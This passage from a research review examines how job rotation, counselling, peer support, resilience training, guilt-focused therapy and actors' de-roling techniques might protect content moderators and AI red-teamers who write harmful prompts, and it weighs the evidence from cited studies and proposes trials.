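Moving from severe to mild material should reduce exposure to the worst content, but this depends on knowing what counts as mild. TaskUs, a contractor that employs moderators, found that its own staff regarded bullying, harassment and attacks on people's race, religion or gender as moderately severe. Such content caused them less immediate distress than the most graphic material, but hateful posts can also slowly change how someone sees other people. TaskUs also reports that its moderators suffered no significant negative effects and credits its wellness services, but it has a commercial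 interest in this result because it sells moderation.

Rotating workers off harmful material is meant to let them recover. It also reduces their total exposure, unless the employer makes up for the break with longer hours on that material afterwards.

Rotation can also happen within a shift. Some queues contain one kind of harmful content, while others mix harmless and disturbing posts, so moderators don't know what is coming next. Advice conflicts on which is better. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) simulated moderation queues, gave each report a toxicity score, and counted the longest run of toxic reports a moderator would see. It treats alternating toxic and harmless reports as ideal, with toxic runs of no more than one or two. Zevo Health, which sells wellbeing support for moderators, instead recommends working with similar types of content, because this can help lower the startle response.

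Harmless posts give moderators short pauses, but they may also make the next corpse more of a shock. The simulation can't settle this because it modelled what moderators would see, not how they would feel. An employer could try to provide pauses and reduce the shock by grouping similar posts into short, labelled batches with harmless work in between.

### Recommendations for moderators

*Awe Versus Aww* proposes a scheduled rotation in which moderators take extended breaks, like professors' sabbaticals. The proposal is based on evidence that sabbaticals reduce burnout in crisis workers. The paper's own experiment tested the effect of looking at pictures during short breaks, so it provides no direct evidence about long ones.

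Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that moderators sometimes need to switch to other work for weeks or months. They list rotation among the working practices that employers could change, but didn't measure it. Their comparison of American moderators with data labellers and technical support workers gives some idea of what such a move might offer. Interviewers diagnosed a current mood disorder in three of the 19 moderators and in none of the 26 others. However, ten of the 26 reported hazardous drinking, compared with two of the moderators. Work without harmful material, such as customer support, can also be stressful.

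The comparison also doesn't show that a moderator who changed jobs would recover, and former moderators in Africa were no less distressed than current ones.

Employers would also have to decide when to move people. Gauthier and colleagues suggest watching for slower reactions and lower efficiency, or asking moderators to rate their distress, with safeguards that stop the employer from linking answers to individuals. Those safeguards would encourage honest answers, but the employer wouldn't know who was distressed, so those moderators would have to ask for a move themselves. A fixed schedule removes the need to ask, but it will move some people too late and others while they are coping well.

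### Evidence from other jobs

Research on police who investigate child exploitation online is the closest comparison, but it concerns control over exposure more than rotation. *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* (Spence, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which investigators coped partly by choosing when, where and for how long they viewed material. They also took breaks when they noticed themselves reacting badly. Moderators may not be free to do other tasks or rotate out.

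Some of the 11 moderators Spence and colleagues interviewed had some say in what they reviewed. One valued being free to refuse child abuse material on a given day. Another said colleagues took over images that someone found too difficult. The study didn't measure symptoms, so it can't show that these swaps kept anyone well. But if having control is what helps, compulsory rotation could backfire by moving people from material they can handle to material they can't.

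In social work, the argument for variety is that it makes work more meaningful, not that it reduces exposure. Pendse and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Bell, Kulkarni and Dalton, which advised managers to give each social worker a mix of cases. Compassion fatigue can set in when people feel that they have little impact, or that they do rote work instead of using all their skills. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend giving red-teamers a variety of projects, but they don't report whether social workers with varied caseloads had fewer symptoms.

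Rotation has a similar purpose in ordinary workplaces. Mlekus, Lehmann and Maier (2022), in *New work situations call for familiar work design methods*, consider it as a remedy for jobs that digital assistants have made monotonous. Almost any new task may be welcome in a monotonous job, but a moderator's new task may be more upsetting than the old one, so a benefit in a factory or office wouldn't show that rotation protects moderators.

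### A red-teamer who changes subject every two weeks

Suppose three red-teamers cover extremist speech, self-harm and child safety. Each works 15 hours a week, the median for red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey. They could each keep one subject for 12 weeks or swap every two weeks. Suppose also that each red-teamer needs six hours of background reading for a new subject and three hours to catch up when returning to one.

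| For each red-teamer over 12 weeks | Keeps one subject | Swaps every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading | 6 hours | 27 hours |
| Writing prompts and reading replies | 174 hours | 153 hours |
| Testing time on each subject covered | 174 hours | 51 hours |
| Longest stretch on one subject | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 180 hours | 180 hours |

The reading times are invented, but any subject that needs preparation would produce the same kind of trade-off. Rotation cuts the time someone spends writing as an abuser by more than two thirds. If long spells in one role cause the harm, this should help. But rotation also more than quadruples the background reading, which may include extremist blogs or forums that encourage self-harm. If that reading causes the harm, rotation could make it worse. Rotation also means that all three people work on child safety instead of one.

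Roles differ in their emotional effects as well as their subjects. A red-teamer might write as a recruiter for an extremist group, then as a teenager who wants to die, then as a man grooming a child. Playing the teenager may cause little guilt, but the red-teamer might start to feel the same hopelessness. Someone who has self-harmed could find that role much harder than playing the extremist. A rotation that put everyone on every subject would not account for these differences. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that employers should ask new staff what they are comfortable with and offer alternatives. That would be a sensible condition for any rotation.

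The effect of swapping subjects on guilt is hard to predict. A new subject might stop someone from dwelling on what they wrote last week. It might also give them more to feel guilty about, because someone already troubled by how well they could imitate a racist may discover that they can imitate a child abuser too.

Swapping tasks also affects the quality of testing. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* suggests considering new assignments between rounds to bring fresh perspectives to each harm and keep people creative. It also advises giving people time to learn their new assignments and matching experts to the harms they know. These recommendations are about finding more flaws and don't address wellbeing.

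Rotating red-teamers every two weeks could move them just as they have learned a group's coded language. With less expertise in the new task, they might need more attempts to get a harmful reply, and so write more harmful prompts. But some red-teamers feel worse about themselves as they get better at the work, so staying a beginner might protect them a little.

Rotation can also move red-teamers away from harms they recognise from their own lives. Pendse and colleagues quote a red-teamer who said that you get more interesting results when you "use your own experience to attack the system". A Muslim tester, for example, may notice an insult that others miss. But a red-teamer warned Zhang and colleagues that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself could have a long-term effect. That person wanted a diverse team but didn't think work should be assigned on lived experience alone.

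Under the two-week schedule, the Muslim tester would spend four weeks out of every six away from extremist speech. This might spare them some pain, but the people who took over might miss problems the tester would have caught. Letting the tester decide whether to rotate would respect their judgement, though it wouldn't guarantee their safety.

### Moving to work without harmful material

The same red-teamer could instead alternate two weeks on extremist speech with two weeks of harmless work, such as maintaining the testing software, writing instructions for new staff, or analysing failure rates without reading the transcripts. Over 12 weeks, they would spend 90 hours with harmful material instead of 180. They would have only one subject to learn, and they would get regular breaks from writing harmful prompts and playing a character.

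The time away could also help workers' careers. Several of the content workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed saw few prospects in the job, and one said the only way to grow was to learn a new skill and leave. Training during working hours would be more useful to them than moving to a different queue.

The main drawback is cost, because the company would need twice as many red-teamers to do the same amount of testing. If it didn't hire the extra people, it might call red-teamers back early whenever a release was due. Swapping subjects requires only enough extra staff to cover the additional preparation. Whether breaks are paid also matters. Pendse and colleagues note that companies often hire red-teamers by the project and assign them a focus area. These workers may already get unpaid breaks between projects, but worrying about money makes it harder to recover.

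Moderation and data labelling may be the easiest jobs for a red-teamer's employer to offer, but they wouldn't count as harmless work. Of the nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey, four also did both jobs and another labelled data. Moving to moderation might relieve red-teamers' guilt, because they would stop writing harmful prompts. But they would still see harmful material, with less control over what came next, so their intrusive memories might get worse. Most of the nine had already worked with both hate speech and self-harm, so moving between those subjects might not offer much novelty.

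Testing a model as an ordinary user would be a compromise, since the red-teamer wouldn't have to pose as someone malicious but the model could still return something disturbing. Microsoft recommends including this kind of testing and notes that it may take less time than adversarial work.

In a shared office, switching to harmless tasks may not give workers a complete break from harmful material. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that it was jarring to walk past coworkers' screens and see what they were viewing. To avoid this, workers on harmless tasks would need to sit elsewhere or work from home.

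Returning to the same disturbing transcript every few weeks might also strengthen a memory that was starting to fade, because people generally remember things better when they encounter them at intervals than all at once. This is less of a concern when each return brings new material, and it isn't a reason to pack all the exposure into one long spell. But the timing of breaks is worth studying, as well as their length. Gauthier and colleagues similarly call for research on how employers time and group harmful content.

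### How to test rotation

Comparing people who rotate to harmless work with people who don't would confuse the effect of a break with the effect of seeing less material. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly assigning red-teamers to four schedules for six weeks, all at 15 hours a week and the same pay.

| Schedule | Hours with harmful material |
|---|---|
| One subject throughout | 90 |
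| A new subject every two weeks | 90 |
| One subject, with harmless work in weeks three and four | 60 |
| One subject, with five hours of harmless work every week | 60 |

Researchers would also assign the topics at random, after letting participants rule out any they couldn't face. Each evening, participants would report their guilt, their intrusive memories, and any thoughts that seemed to belong to a character. They would complete a questionnaire about general distress at the start, at the end, and a month later.

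If spending a long time in one role causes harm, red-teamers who switch subjects should have fewer of their character's thoughts than those who stay on one subject. If preparing for new roles causes harm, those who switch should feel worse than those who don't. To test whether the background reading causes the harm, researchers could have a colleague give half of those who switch a short briefing instead of the reading.

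If the total amount of harmful material matters most, changing subject should make little difference, and both groups with harmless work should do better than the group that stays on one subject throughout. If people need an unbroken rest to recover, the group that does two straight weeks of harmless work should do better than the group that does the same hours of it spread over six weeks.

The study would need about 64 people on each of the four schedules, or 256 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two schedules. Few companies have that many red-teamers. Researchers could test the two kinds of break on moderators first, since there are far more of them, and then recruit 128 red-teamers from several companies to compare changing subject with keeping the same one. They should also count the serious flaws each group finds, because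 a company is unlikely to keep a schedule that makes its testing much worse.

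## Counselling, peer support and resilience training

Unlike exposure limits, softening tools and rotation, which change what reaches the worker, counselling, peer support and training are meant to change how the worker copes. They could therefore help with guilt over writing a harmful prompt as well as with memories of an image. The evidence that they help moderators comes mostly from surveys comparing people who use a service with people who don't, and from training studies that followed moderators without a comparison group.

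### Wellbeing services

In the anonymous survey reported in *Content moderator coping strategies*, 117 moderators had a wellbeing service at work, and about two thirds of them used it. Users scored no better than non-users on distress or secondary trauma. They averaged 13.2 on the CORE-10 distress scale, compared with 12.6 for non-users, and secondary trauma scores were almost identical (44.6 and 44.4). Judging from the published standard errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in distress runs from 1.5 points lower for users to 2.7 points higher.

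Having a service available was more clearly linked to better wellbeing than using it was. The 117 moderators with a service scored 3.5 points lower on CORE-10 and 10.7 points lower on the secondary trauma scale than the 16 without one. If the counselling had caused this gap, moderators who used it should have done better than those who didn't. It seems more likely that employers who pay for counselling also treat their staff better in other ways, though 16 people is a very small comparison group.

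Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators at a single company had a more hopeful result. The 109 moderators who used the company's service had less secondary trauma than the 50 who never did (p = 0.036), but the two groups did not differ significantly in distress or general wellbeing.

The results do not show that the service helped with trauma but not with distress. Each gap, in standard deviations, is roughly √F × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where F is the published test statistic and n₁ and n₂ are the two group sizes.

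| Comparison at the single company | Gap in secondary trauma | Gap in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Used the service or never used it | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Worried about confidentiality or not | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The gaps between users and non-users in trauma and distress are almost the same size, but the trauma gap falls just inside the usual threshold for significance and the distress gap just outside it. The distress gap probably favoured users too, since the two scores were so closely correlated. But the trauma result is fragile, because its p-value of 0.036 is above the threshold of about 0.017 that applies after correcting for the three outcomes.

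Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) says that the service "made a real difference" to moderators' mental health. This goes further than the survey, in which 40 per cent of the moderators thought the service had improved their mental health and 61 per cent said it made them feel valued or heard. Feeling valued is a good reason to offer a service, and may make people less likely to quit. But the experiments on greyscale and imagined glass found that people can believe a protection works even when it does little for their symptoms.

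Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved since the move. Spence and DeMarco suggest the moderators' support service may be the reason, because the company tailored it to their work. Better pay or fewer angry customers may also explain the improvement.

Symptoms were linked much more strongly to worries about confidentiality than to use of the service. Almost a third of moderators at the company had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they were far more distressed than the rest. The anonymous survey found a similar pattern, although moderators with these worries were no less likely to use the service. They may attend sessions but say little. The link could also arise because people in distress have more to hide, or because moderators who distrust their employer in general are unhappy for other reasons.

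Some of that distrust may be justified. *Content moderator coping strategies* cites a 2019 Intercept article about an internal letter claiming that trauma counsellors had been pressured to reveal confidential information about Facebook moderators. To solve a problem like that, an employer would have to stop managers from seeing counsellors' notes, and probably from knowing who attends, because encouraging people to open up wouldn't be enough.

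Moderators also want counsellors who understand the job. Spence and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had handled child sexual abuse material, and all described therapy as useful. But they held back with therapists who had no experience of such material, partly because they feared traumatising the therapists. They preferred compulsory one-to-one sessions with a specialist.

The surveys give only mixed support for specialist services. In the anonymous survey, moderators who thought the service didn't understand the pressure of their job scored 2.9 points higher on CORE-10 than those who thought it did. At the single company, there was no significant link, and 18 per cent of moderators felt misunderstood by a service designed for them. Both surveys recorded whether moderators used the service never, occasionally or often, but not the number of sessions, what the counsellors did or what training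 they had.

### Talking to colleagues

The evidence for peer support looks stronger. In the anonymous survey, 121 moderators talked to colleagues about things they found distressing at work, and 24 didn't. Those who talked to colleagues had less distress and less secondary trauma. The test statistics imply gaps of about one standard deviation, roughly three times the gaps between users and non-users of counselling at the single company. Talking to people outside work had no detectable link with distress or secondary trauma.

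Moderators who felt able to talk to management were less distressed, but those who actually did weren't significantly less distressed than those who didn't. Knowing that a manager would listen may matter more than the conversation. Or, as with counselling, workplaces where people feel able to talk to managers may be better in general, which could explain the lower distress.

Moderators interviewed by Spence et al. preferred support from colleagues because colleagues had already seen the material. They didn't need protecting from it, and could reassure a moderator that a strong reaction was normal. Friends and relatives often didn't want to hear about the work, and some moderators gave them vague answers to discourage questions.

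Moderators can support each other without talking about the material. One moderator ran team sessions of 30 minutes to an hour in which people could talk about films, tell jokes or play games, but couldn't discuss work. Another attended a monthly group about problems in the company and wanted it to meet more often. A survey question about "talking to colleagues" can't show whether moderators benefit from describing what they saw, complaining about management or taking their minds off work.

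Gauthier and colleagues asked moderators how many people they had told about at least some aspect of their work. Among the 90 international moderators who reported a qualifying trauma, each additional person told was associated with a PTSD score 1.3 points lower (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 2.5). Depression was also slightly lower among international moderators who had told more people. There was no clear link with PTSD or depression in the American sample, but it could have been too small to detect one.

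### Why people who seek help may look better or worse

Distressed people are more likely to seek counselling, which can make effective counselling look ineffective. If counselling lowered CORE-10 scores by three points, and the moderators who chose it started three points above their colleagues, a survey taken afterwards would find the same average in both groups. This could have happened in the anonymous survey, so the lack of a difference isn't strong evidence against counselling.

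The bias can also make counselling look more effective than it is. Moderators who trust their employer, have time to leave the queue and are comfortable talking about their feelings may be more likely to use counselling and healthier to begin with, so they would look better than non-users even if the counselling did nothing. Moderators who cope by avoiding their problems may stay away from counselling and also be more distressed.

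Staff departures also complicate the comparison. If counselling fails and the most distressed moderators who used it quit, those who remain will look healthy. But counselling might also help a moderator decide to leave a job that is harming them, and a survey of current staff would miss that possible success.

The results on colleagues have the same problem. People often withdraw when they are depressed, so distress may cause their silence. A friendly team with a reasonable workload could produce both more conversation and fewer symptoms. Conversation could also do some harm that the results don't show, since a moderator who describes a video in detail exposes a colleague to it. Researchers could learn more by measuring distress before people use a service or join a team, then following everyone, including those who leave.

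### Resilience training

Resilience training avoids some of this bias when employers offer it to everyone. The best-known programme is the TaskUs Method, from the contractor whose staff rated how severe different kinds of content were. Steiger and colleagues evaluated the first version in 2022, following moderators from their second week in the job to their third month. Burnout and secondary traumatic stress didn't get significantly worse, while resilience and compassion satisfaction fell slightly. The study ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when moderators had other sources of stress.

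TaskUs then revised the programme to include more practical exercises. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) studied 311 moderators who were offered the revised version. Coaches and licensed professionals ran sessions during paid working time, and attendance was 80 to 90 per cent. Themes included calming the nervous system, cognitive control, imagination, teamwork, music and visual games. Participants practised through role plays, discussions and other activities, with little formal teaching.

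Average secondary traumatic stress hardly changed between the first survey and the third, going from 21.10 to 21.16 on ProQOL's subscale, which runs from 10 to 50. But 311 people took the first survey and only 131 took the third, so the two averages describe different groups. The 131 had started lower, with an average of 20.19. The starting average for the other 180 must therefore have been (311 × 21.10 − 131 × 20.19) / 180, or about 21.8.

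The same calculation gives the missing group's other scores:

| Average score | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress, the 131 who took all three | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Secondary traumatic stress, the other 180 | 21.8 | 22.3 | Not measured |
| Burnout, the 131 who took all three | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Burnout, the other 180 | 18.0 | 19.4 | Not measured |

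Among the people who took all three surveys, secondary traumatic stress rose by about one point instead of 0.06. That rise could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 2.7. But the 180 people who didn't take the third survey were already doing somewhat worse, especially on burnout. If their stress had then risen as much as the others' did between the second and third surveys, the average for all 311 people would have been about 22.2 at the third survey.

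Many of the 180 may have joined too late to take a third survey, and others may have declined it or left the company. Savio and colleagues couldn't tell these groups apart, so it's possible that the training kept scores stable mainly among people who were coping well enough to stay.

The other measures worsened between the first and third surveys. Burnout rose by 1.2 points, compassion satisfaction fell by 1.6 and resilience fell by 0.9. These changes are small, at about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, but statistically significant. Resilience might have fallen further without the resilience programme, but the study can't show this.

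Savio and colleagues also describe perceived stress as stable, because neither of their comparisons between consecutive surveys found a significant change. But the average rose from 11.95 at the first survey, in the scale's low range, to 15.07 at the third, in its moderate range. TaskUs added the stress questionnaire late, so nobody answered it at both of those surveys. Treated as separate groups, the two sets of respondents differ by 3.1 points (95 per cent interval about 1.0 to 5.2). The people surveyed at the third point had joined earlier, so the difference may reflect when they were hired rather than how long they had been moderating. Even so, these results are a poor basis for saying that stress didn't rise.

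The study also followed people for less than its stated 18 months, which was the length of the whole survey period. The 131 moderators had been in the job for an average of 2.3 months at the first survey and 13.6 months at the third, so the study followed them for about 11 months on average. Some had therefore been moderating, and could have been attending sessions, for weeks before anyone measured their symptoms.

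All the researchers worked for TaskUs, which has a commercial interest in the result, though they were separate from the team that ran the training. They acknowledge that the study can't establish cause and effect, but TaskUs's publicity describes the stable scores as "proving" that such programmes reduce the effects of the work.

### Would a control group be unethical?

Savio and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to deny moderators support just to create a control group, so they use earlier research on moderators' distress as the comparison. But those studies used different questionnaires and covered people in different jobs and countries. TaskUs also screens applicants with a test meant to identify people at risk of harm, so its moderators might have done better than others even without the training.

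The ethical argument against withholding support for a trial is strongest when the support is counselling for someone who is already ill. It is weaker for a preventive programme with no established benefit, particularly if everyone can still see a counsellor. A company could give half its new moderators the full programme immediately and the other half after six months, while offering both groups ordinary support. With 311 people, such a trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of about a third of a standard deviation.

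*Building a Resilient Workforce* (Steiger, 2020) compared moderators at a US company who were offered a resilience programme with colleagues who weren't. Being offered the programme predicted resilience scores, but the effect was small. The study used the company's past records, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The dissertation also found that resilience and professional quality of life didn't change significantly when the company made weekly attendance compulsory, so more sessions may not produce more benefit. This is weak evidence about the compulsory therapy that some moderators want, because one-to-one counselling can address a person's own problems in a way that group training can't.

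### Changing how people think about the work

Cognitive behavioural therapy is more targeted than general resilience training. It teaches people to notice and test the thoughts that make them feel worse. Gauthier and colleagues found that negative automatic thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", were the strongest and most consistent predictor of moderators' PTSD and depression symptoms. In the American sample, these thoughts also predicted symptoms three months later.

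Those results make the therapy worth trying, but they don't show that changing the thoughts would prevent illness. The three-month analysis doesn't appear to have adjusted for the symptoms people had at the start. Someone who was already depressed would probably have had gloomy thoughts at the start and still have been depressed three months later, so the thoughts could be part of the depression rather than its cause.

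Avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking to forget, was also associated with worse symptoms in both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples and at the company Spence and DeMarco studied. Spence and DeMarco found that people who tackled problems directly were less distressed, and recommend training people to do this, but Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link among international moderators. Tackling a problem directly may help only if the moderator can fix it, and moderators can rarely change a quota or a disturbing queue.

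*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Workshop for Content Moderators*, from Universidad Europea de Valencia, describes a Spanish pilot that tested whether the workshop was practical and acceptable. A clinical psychologist gave 12 moderators four weekly group sessions of 90 minutes. The sessions covered the effects of other people's trauma, irrational thoughts, ways of handling emotions, and finally social support, sleep and work habits. Participants completed questionnaires on distress and PTSD symptoms at the start and after four and 12 weeks.

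The trial finished in August 2024, but its registry entry, last updated that December, lists no results. Even good results would be weak evidence that the workshop works, because the trial had no comparison group. With 12 people, it could also reliably detect only an improvement of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. It could still show whether moderators attend, find the exercises relevant and want to continue, which would be useful to know before a larger trial.

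### What would transfer to a red-teamer

If red-teamers are upset by what they read, help designed for moderators should need little adaptation. A counsellor can teach someone to calm down after reading disturbing text, whether a user or a chatbot wrote it. Help with sleep, drinking and conflict at work should also work for red-teamers. Some red-teamers are under as much strain from deadlines and hostile colleagues as from harmful content, and a counsellor can help them decide what to raise with a manager.

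Guilt about writing harmful prompts is hard to treat with calming techniques such as breathing exercises, because someone can be calm and still feel guilty. The exercises might help a red-teamer sleep after writing a convincing threat against a child, but they don't help the person decide what it means that they could write it.

The Spanish workshop's session on irrational thoughts is closer to what red-teamers need. A red-teamer might think, "Only a bad person could have come up with that." A therapist could ask where the idea came from, which may be two weeks of assigned reading and a lot of practice. The therapist could also ask whether the red-teamer wanted to do what the prompt described, which could help them see that being able to imagine cruelty is different from wanting to commit it.

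Some guilty thoughts are rational. If a red-teamer's work has hurt a real person, such as a colleague who had to read the output, a therapist who treated the guilt only as a thinking error would overlook that harm. Red-teamers who feel guilty because their employer ignores their findings may need the employer to act on those findings more than they need therapy.

Talking to colleagues could also work differently for red-teamers. Unlike moderators, who describe material other people made, red-teamers describe prompts they wrote themselves, and may fear that colleagues will wonder how they thought of them. But colleagues who have written similar prompts may be the only people who can convincingly say that it's normal to feel strange afterwards. Discussing the feeling but not the wording of the prompt would offer some of that reassurance without exposing anyone else to the prompt.

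### Treatments for guilt after trauma

Psychologists have developed several treatments for people who feel guilty about what they did or failed to do in war. Trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy is the most direct and takes about six sessions. The patient works with a therapist to examine what they knew at the time, what choices they had, how much of the outcome they caused and why they acted as they did. People often judge an old decision using knowledge they gained only later, and the therapist tries to correct this. They then discuss the patient's values and how the patient can live by them without using guilt as a punishment.

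Sonya Norman and colleagues tested this therapy in a randomised trial with 145 US veterans who felt guilty about a traumatic event during a deployment. The therapy reduced guilt, PTSD symptoms and depression more than supportive therapy did. This is much better evidence than any study of moderators' counselling provides, because participants were assigned to treatments at random and both groups saw a therapist.

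Adaptive Disclosure, which Brett Litz and colleagues developed for service members, relies more on imagination. For moral injury, the patient describes what happened as if to a compassionate person whose moral judgement they respect, then imagines that person's reply. In a randomised trial with 122 marines and sailors, it treated PTSD about as well as cognitive processing therapy, an established treatment. A later trial with 174 veterans found that an enhanced version improved everyday functioning more than a therapy focused on current problems.

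Shira Maguen, who led several studies of killing in combat, helped to develop a treatment called Impact of Killing. It addresses the killing directly, then works towards self-forgiveness and a plan for making amends. In a pilot trial with 33 veterans, those who received it had fewer PTSD symptoms afterwards than those on a waiting list. All 33 had already completed another trauma therapy, so the trial tested the treatment as an addition to standard care. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the trial also can't show whether the benefit came from this treatment in particular or from seeing any sympathetic therapist.

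These patients differ from red-teamers, so the treatments could work better or worse for red-teamers. Most of the veterans had PTSD, and they felt guilty about real events in which people often died. A red-teamer who feels ashamed of a prompt may have no disorder. A milder problem might need only one or two conversations, and six sessions of therapy could make it seem more serious than it is.

The veterans were also mostly looking back at something that had ended, while a red-teamer may leave a session about guilt and write another abusive prompt the next morning. If therapy makes the work feel acceptable, the red-teamer may be able to continue. But reluctance to write certain things can also be a sound moral judgement. A counsellor paid by the employer shouldn't treat every objection to an assignment as a symptom, and a red-teamer should be able to turn the assignment down.

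Parts of the treatments would also need new content. A red-teamer usually can't make amends to the victim of an invented assault. They might instead learn which flaws their prompts helped to fix, or help warn people about a risk they found. Questions about responsibility could be more useful. An employer, a manager and a model developer all share responsibility for the work, and examining this could ease the guilt of someone who feels solely responsible for a prompt because they typed it.

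The trials therefore support testing a short guilt treatment in red-teamers, but they don't show how well it would work. A first study could randomly assign red-teamers with persistent guilt to three sessions based on guilt reduction therapy or three sessions of ordinary counselling. It should measure guilt and shame separately from fear and distress, then check a few months later whether people still feel better while doing the same work.

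### Who can get help, and what they can say

Counselling can only help red-teamers who have access to it. Five of the nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had used professional support. The other four may not have needed, known about, trusted or had access to it. One interviewee told the researchers that support sessions weren't for vendors, the outside companies that supply many content workers. More than three quarters of the survey's respondents were full-time employees, so it probably overstates access for people on short contracts.

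Contract workers may lose access to counselling before harm appears. A red-teamer might finish a six-week project feeling fine, then start having intrusive memories when the client's counsellor is no longer available. In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, contractors allege that they didn't get proper psychological support even while they were writing prompts. An employer could pay for a fixed number of sessions that workers can use for a year after a project ends. It would need to offer them through an independent provider, so that workers could ask for help without worrying that it would affect their next contract.

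AI companies have acknowledged the risk in their publications. Microsoft's AI red team wrote in 2025 that red-teamers need to be able to step away from the work and get mental health support. OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red-teaming also recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Anthropic let its early crowdworkers choose their own topics and stop when they wanted. These statements omit much of what workers need to know, such as whether contractors qualify for counselling, how many sessions they get, and whether the counsellor has worked with people who write harmful material.

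Moderators' experience suggests that voluntary promises may not be enough. In 2015, the Technology Coalition, an industry group, published guidance on supporting employees who handle child sexual abuse images, but companies didn't have to follow it. In 2020, Meta settled a lawsuit over claims that it had failed to protect moderators from psychological harm. A contract that states what support a worker will get, and for how long, would be easier to enforce than a general commitment to wellbeing.

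Testing models for child abuse imagery makes these questions more urgent. In November 2025, the UK government announced plans to let authorised AI developers and child-safety organisations test whether models can produce such material. It said a group of experts would help design safeguards, including support for testers' wellbeing. Counselling would help more if it were available before testing began, came from someone familiar with child abuse material, and covered writing prompts as well as viewing images.

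Secrecy can keep people from using the support they have. Some of the moderators Spence and colleagues interviewed had signed confidentiality agreements and weren't sure what they could tell anyone. Red-teamers may face tighter restrictions, because they work on unreleased models and know prompts that could help someone misuse them. That risk justifies stopping red-teamers from posting the prompts online, but not from telling a therapist that they spent the week writing as a child abuser.

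A written exception in the confidentiality agreement would remove much of the doubt about what red-teamers may disclose. It could let them tell any licensed clinician what kind of material they wrote, what role they played and how it affected them, but not the model's name or the exact wording of a successful attack. They should also be able to tell a partner or friend what sort of job they do. The employer could give them a short letter explaining the work to an outside therapist, who might otherwise misunderstand why a patient writes threats for work.

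## Separating the writer from the role

Moderators don't write the material they review or pretend to be the people who posted it, so their protections don't address guilt about writing such material or trouble leaving a character behind. Researchers and red-teamers have suggested that red-teamers use actors' routines for leaving a role, work with prompts that somebody else wrote, describe characters in the third person, or have AI models write the prompts. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from interviews and expert opinion.

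### De-roling and debriefing

Pendse and colleagues take the distinction between de-roling and debriefing from Busselle, who writes about actors. In de-roling, actors remind themselves who they are apart from the character, while in debriefing they talk with others about how it felt to play the role.

Actors often use small physical signals to de-role, or get out of character. TheatreArtLife (2024) advises theatre companies to set aside time for de-roling before anyone leaves the building, to treat changing out of costume as the signal to start, and to use each other's real names. Simulated patients, who play patients so that medical students can practise, do something similar. One participant in *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience* compared the character to a coat that the actor hangs up at the end, leaving the character's problems in it.

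Bailey and Dickinson, whom Pendse and colleagues also cite, suggest that actors separate themselves from a role mentally by thinking of it as a friend. This helps them tell their own thoughts from the role's. Few red-teamers would want to think of a harasser as a friend, so Pendse and colleagues suggest imagining the malicious user as a separate person who works alongside them. A red-teamer who has just written a convincing threat could then see it as something that person would say.

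This might stop a character's thoughts from feeling like the red-teamer's own. It would probably do less for guilt, because red-teamers know they invented both the character and the words, whereas actors usually get their lines from a playwright. Another simulated patient had acted some 28 times in an exam scenario about breaking bad news and didn't find it taxing, because the role drew on nothing personal. Red-teamers who use their own experience to attack a model may find it harder to leave the role behind.

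Bailey and Dickinson also recommend de-roling in a separate room. Many red-teamers work from home, so Pendse and colleagues suggest a separate computer profile with its own username, and a different chat application from the one used for ordinary messages. This takes very little effort and would at least keep colleagues' notes about new attacks separate from messages from friends.

Busselle suggests that actors debrief by meeting regularly to discuss how their roles made them feel. Pendse and colleagues propose that red-teamers discuss how it felt to succeed as well as which attacks worked. This is meant to address shame, since someone who worries about having enjoyed tricking a model into writing abuse may be relieved to hear that colleagues enjoyed it too. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that group therapy was "a really nice space" because many people there had similar experiences.

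Pendse and colleagues would also like red-teamers from different companies to meet. Confidentiality agreements cover the attacks, but may still let red-teamers discuss how they feel about them. They also suggest a professional body, modelled on actors' unions, that could bargain for minimum time for de-roling and debriefing.

No controlled study appears to have tested whether de-roling or debriefing reduces symptoms in actors or simulated patients. The closest is a student project in which Blidgen, Worth and Selmore gave seven actors de-roling techniques to use during a play's production and then interviewed two of them. The project could show whether actors find the techniques practical, but seven people are too few to show whether the techniques prevent distress.

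*Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment* describes a project in which clinical psychologists and psychotherapists played patients. The project avoided professional actors because they might struggle to leave the role of someone with a serious disorder. The researchers noted no negative consequences in 294 simulations. Those playing patients were trained to handle difficult emotions and could withdraw at any time. Either may have protected them, or the roles may have been harmless.

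Debriefing can also make people feel worse, at least at first. In *Experiences of medical students and nursing trainees from unexpected death*, trainees said that discussing a simulated death they had been through intensified the experience. One said that the more they talked, "the more I was actually affected by it". They also found it comforting that others had reacted similarly, so the stronger feelings may have been part of coming to terms with the death. But a red-teamer who had felt fine might start to feel guilty after hearing colleagues describe their guilt, which is a reason to keep group debriefing voluntary. Some simulated patients in *Engaging and supporting standardized patients involved in equity-seeking healthcare training* thought an informal chance to give feedback was enough if they trusted the people they worked with.

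De-roling takes only a few minutes, so it would be easy to test. Red-teamers could do a five-minute de-roling routine after half of their sessions, chosen at random, and take a five-minute walk after the others. Each evening they would report any guilt and any thoughts that seemed to belong to the character. The walks would let researchers check whether de-roling helps more than any short break would.

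### Prompts that somebody else wrote

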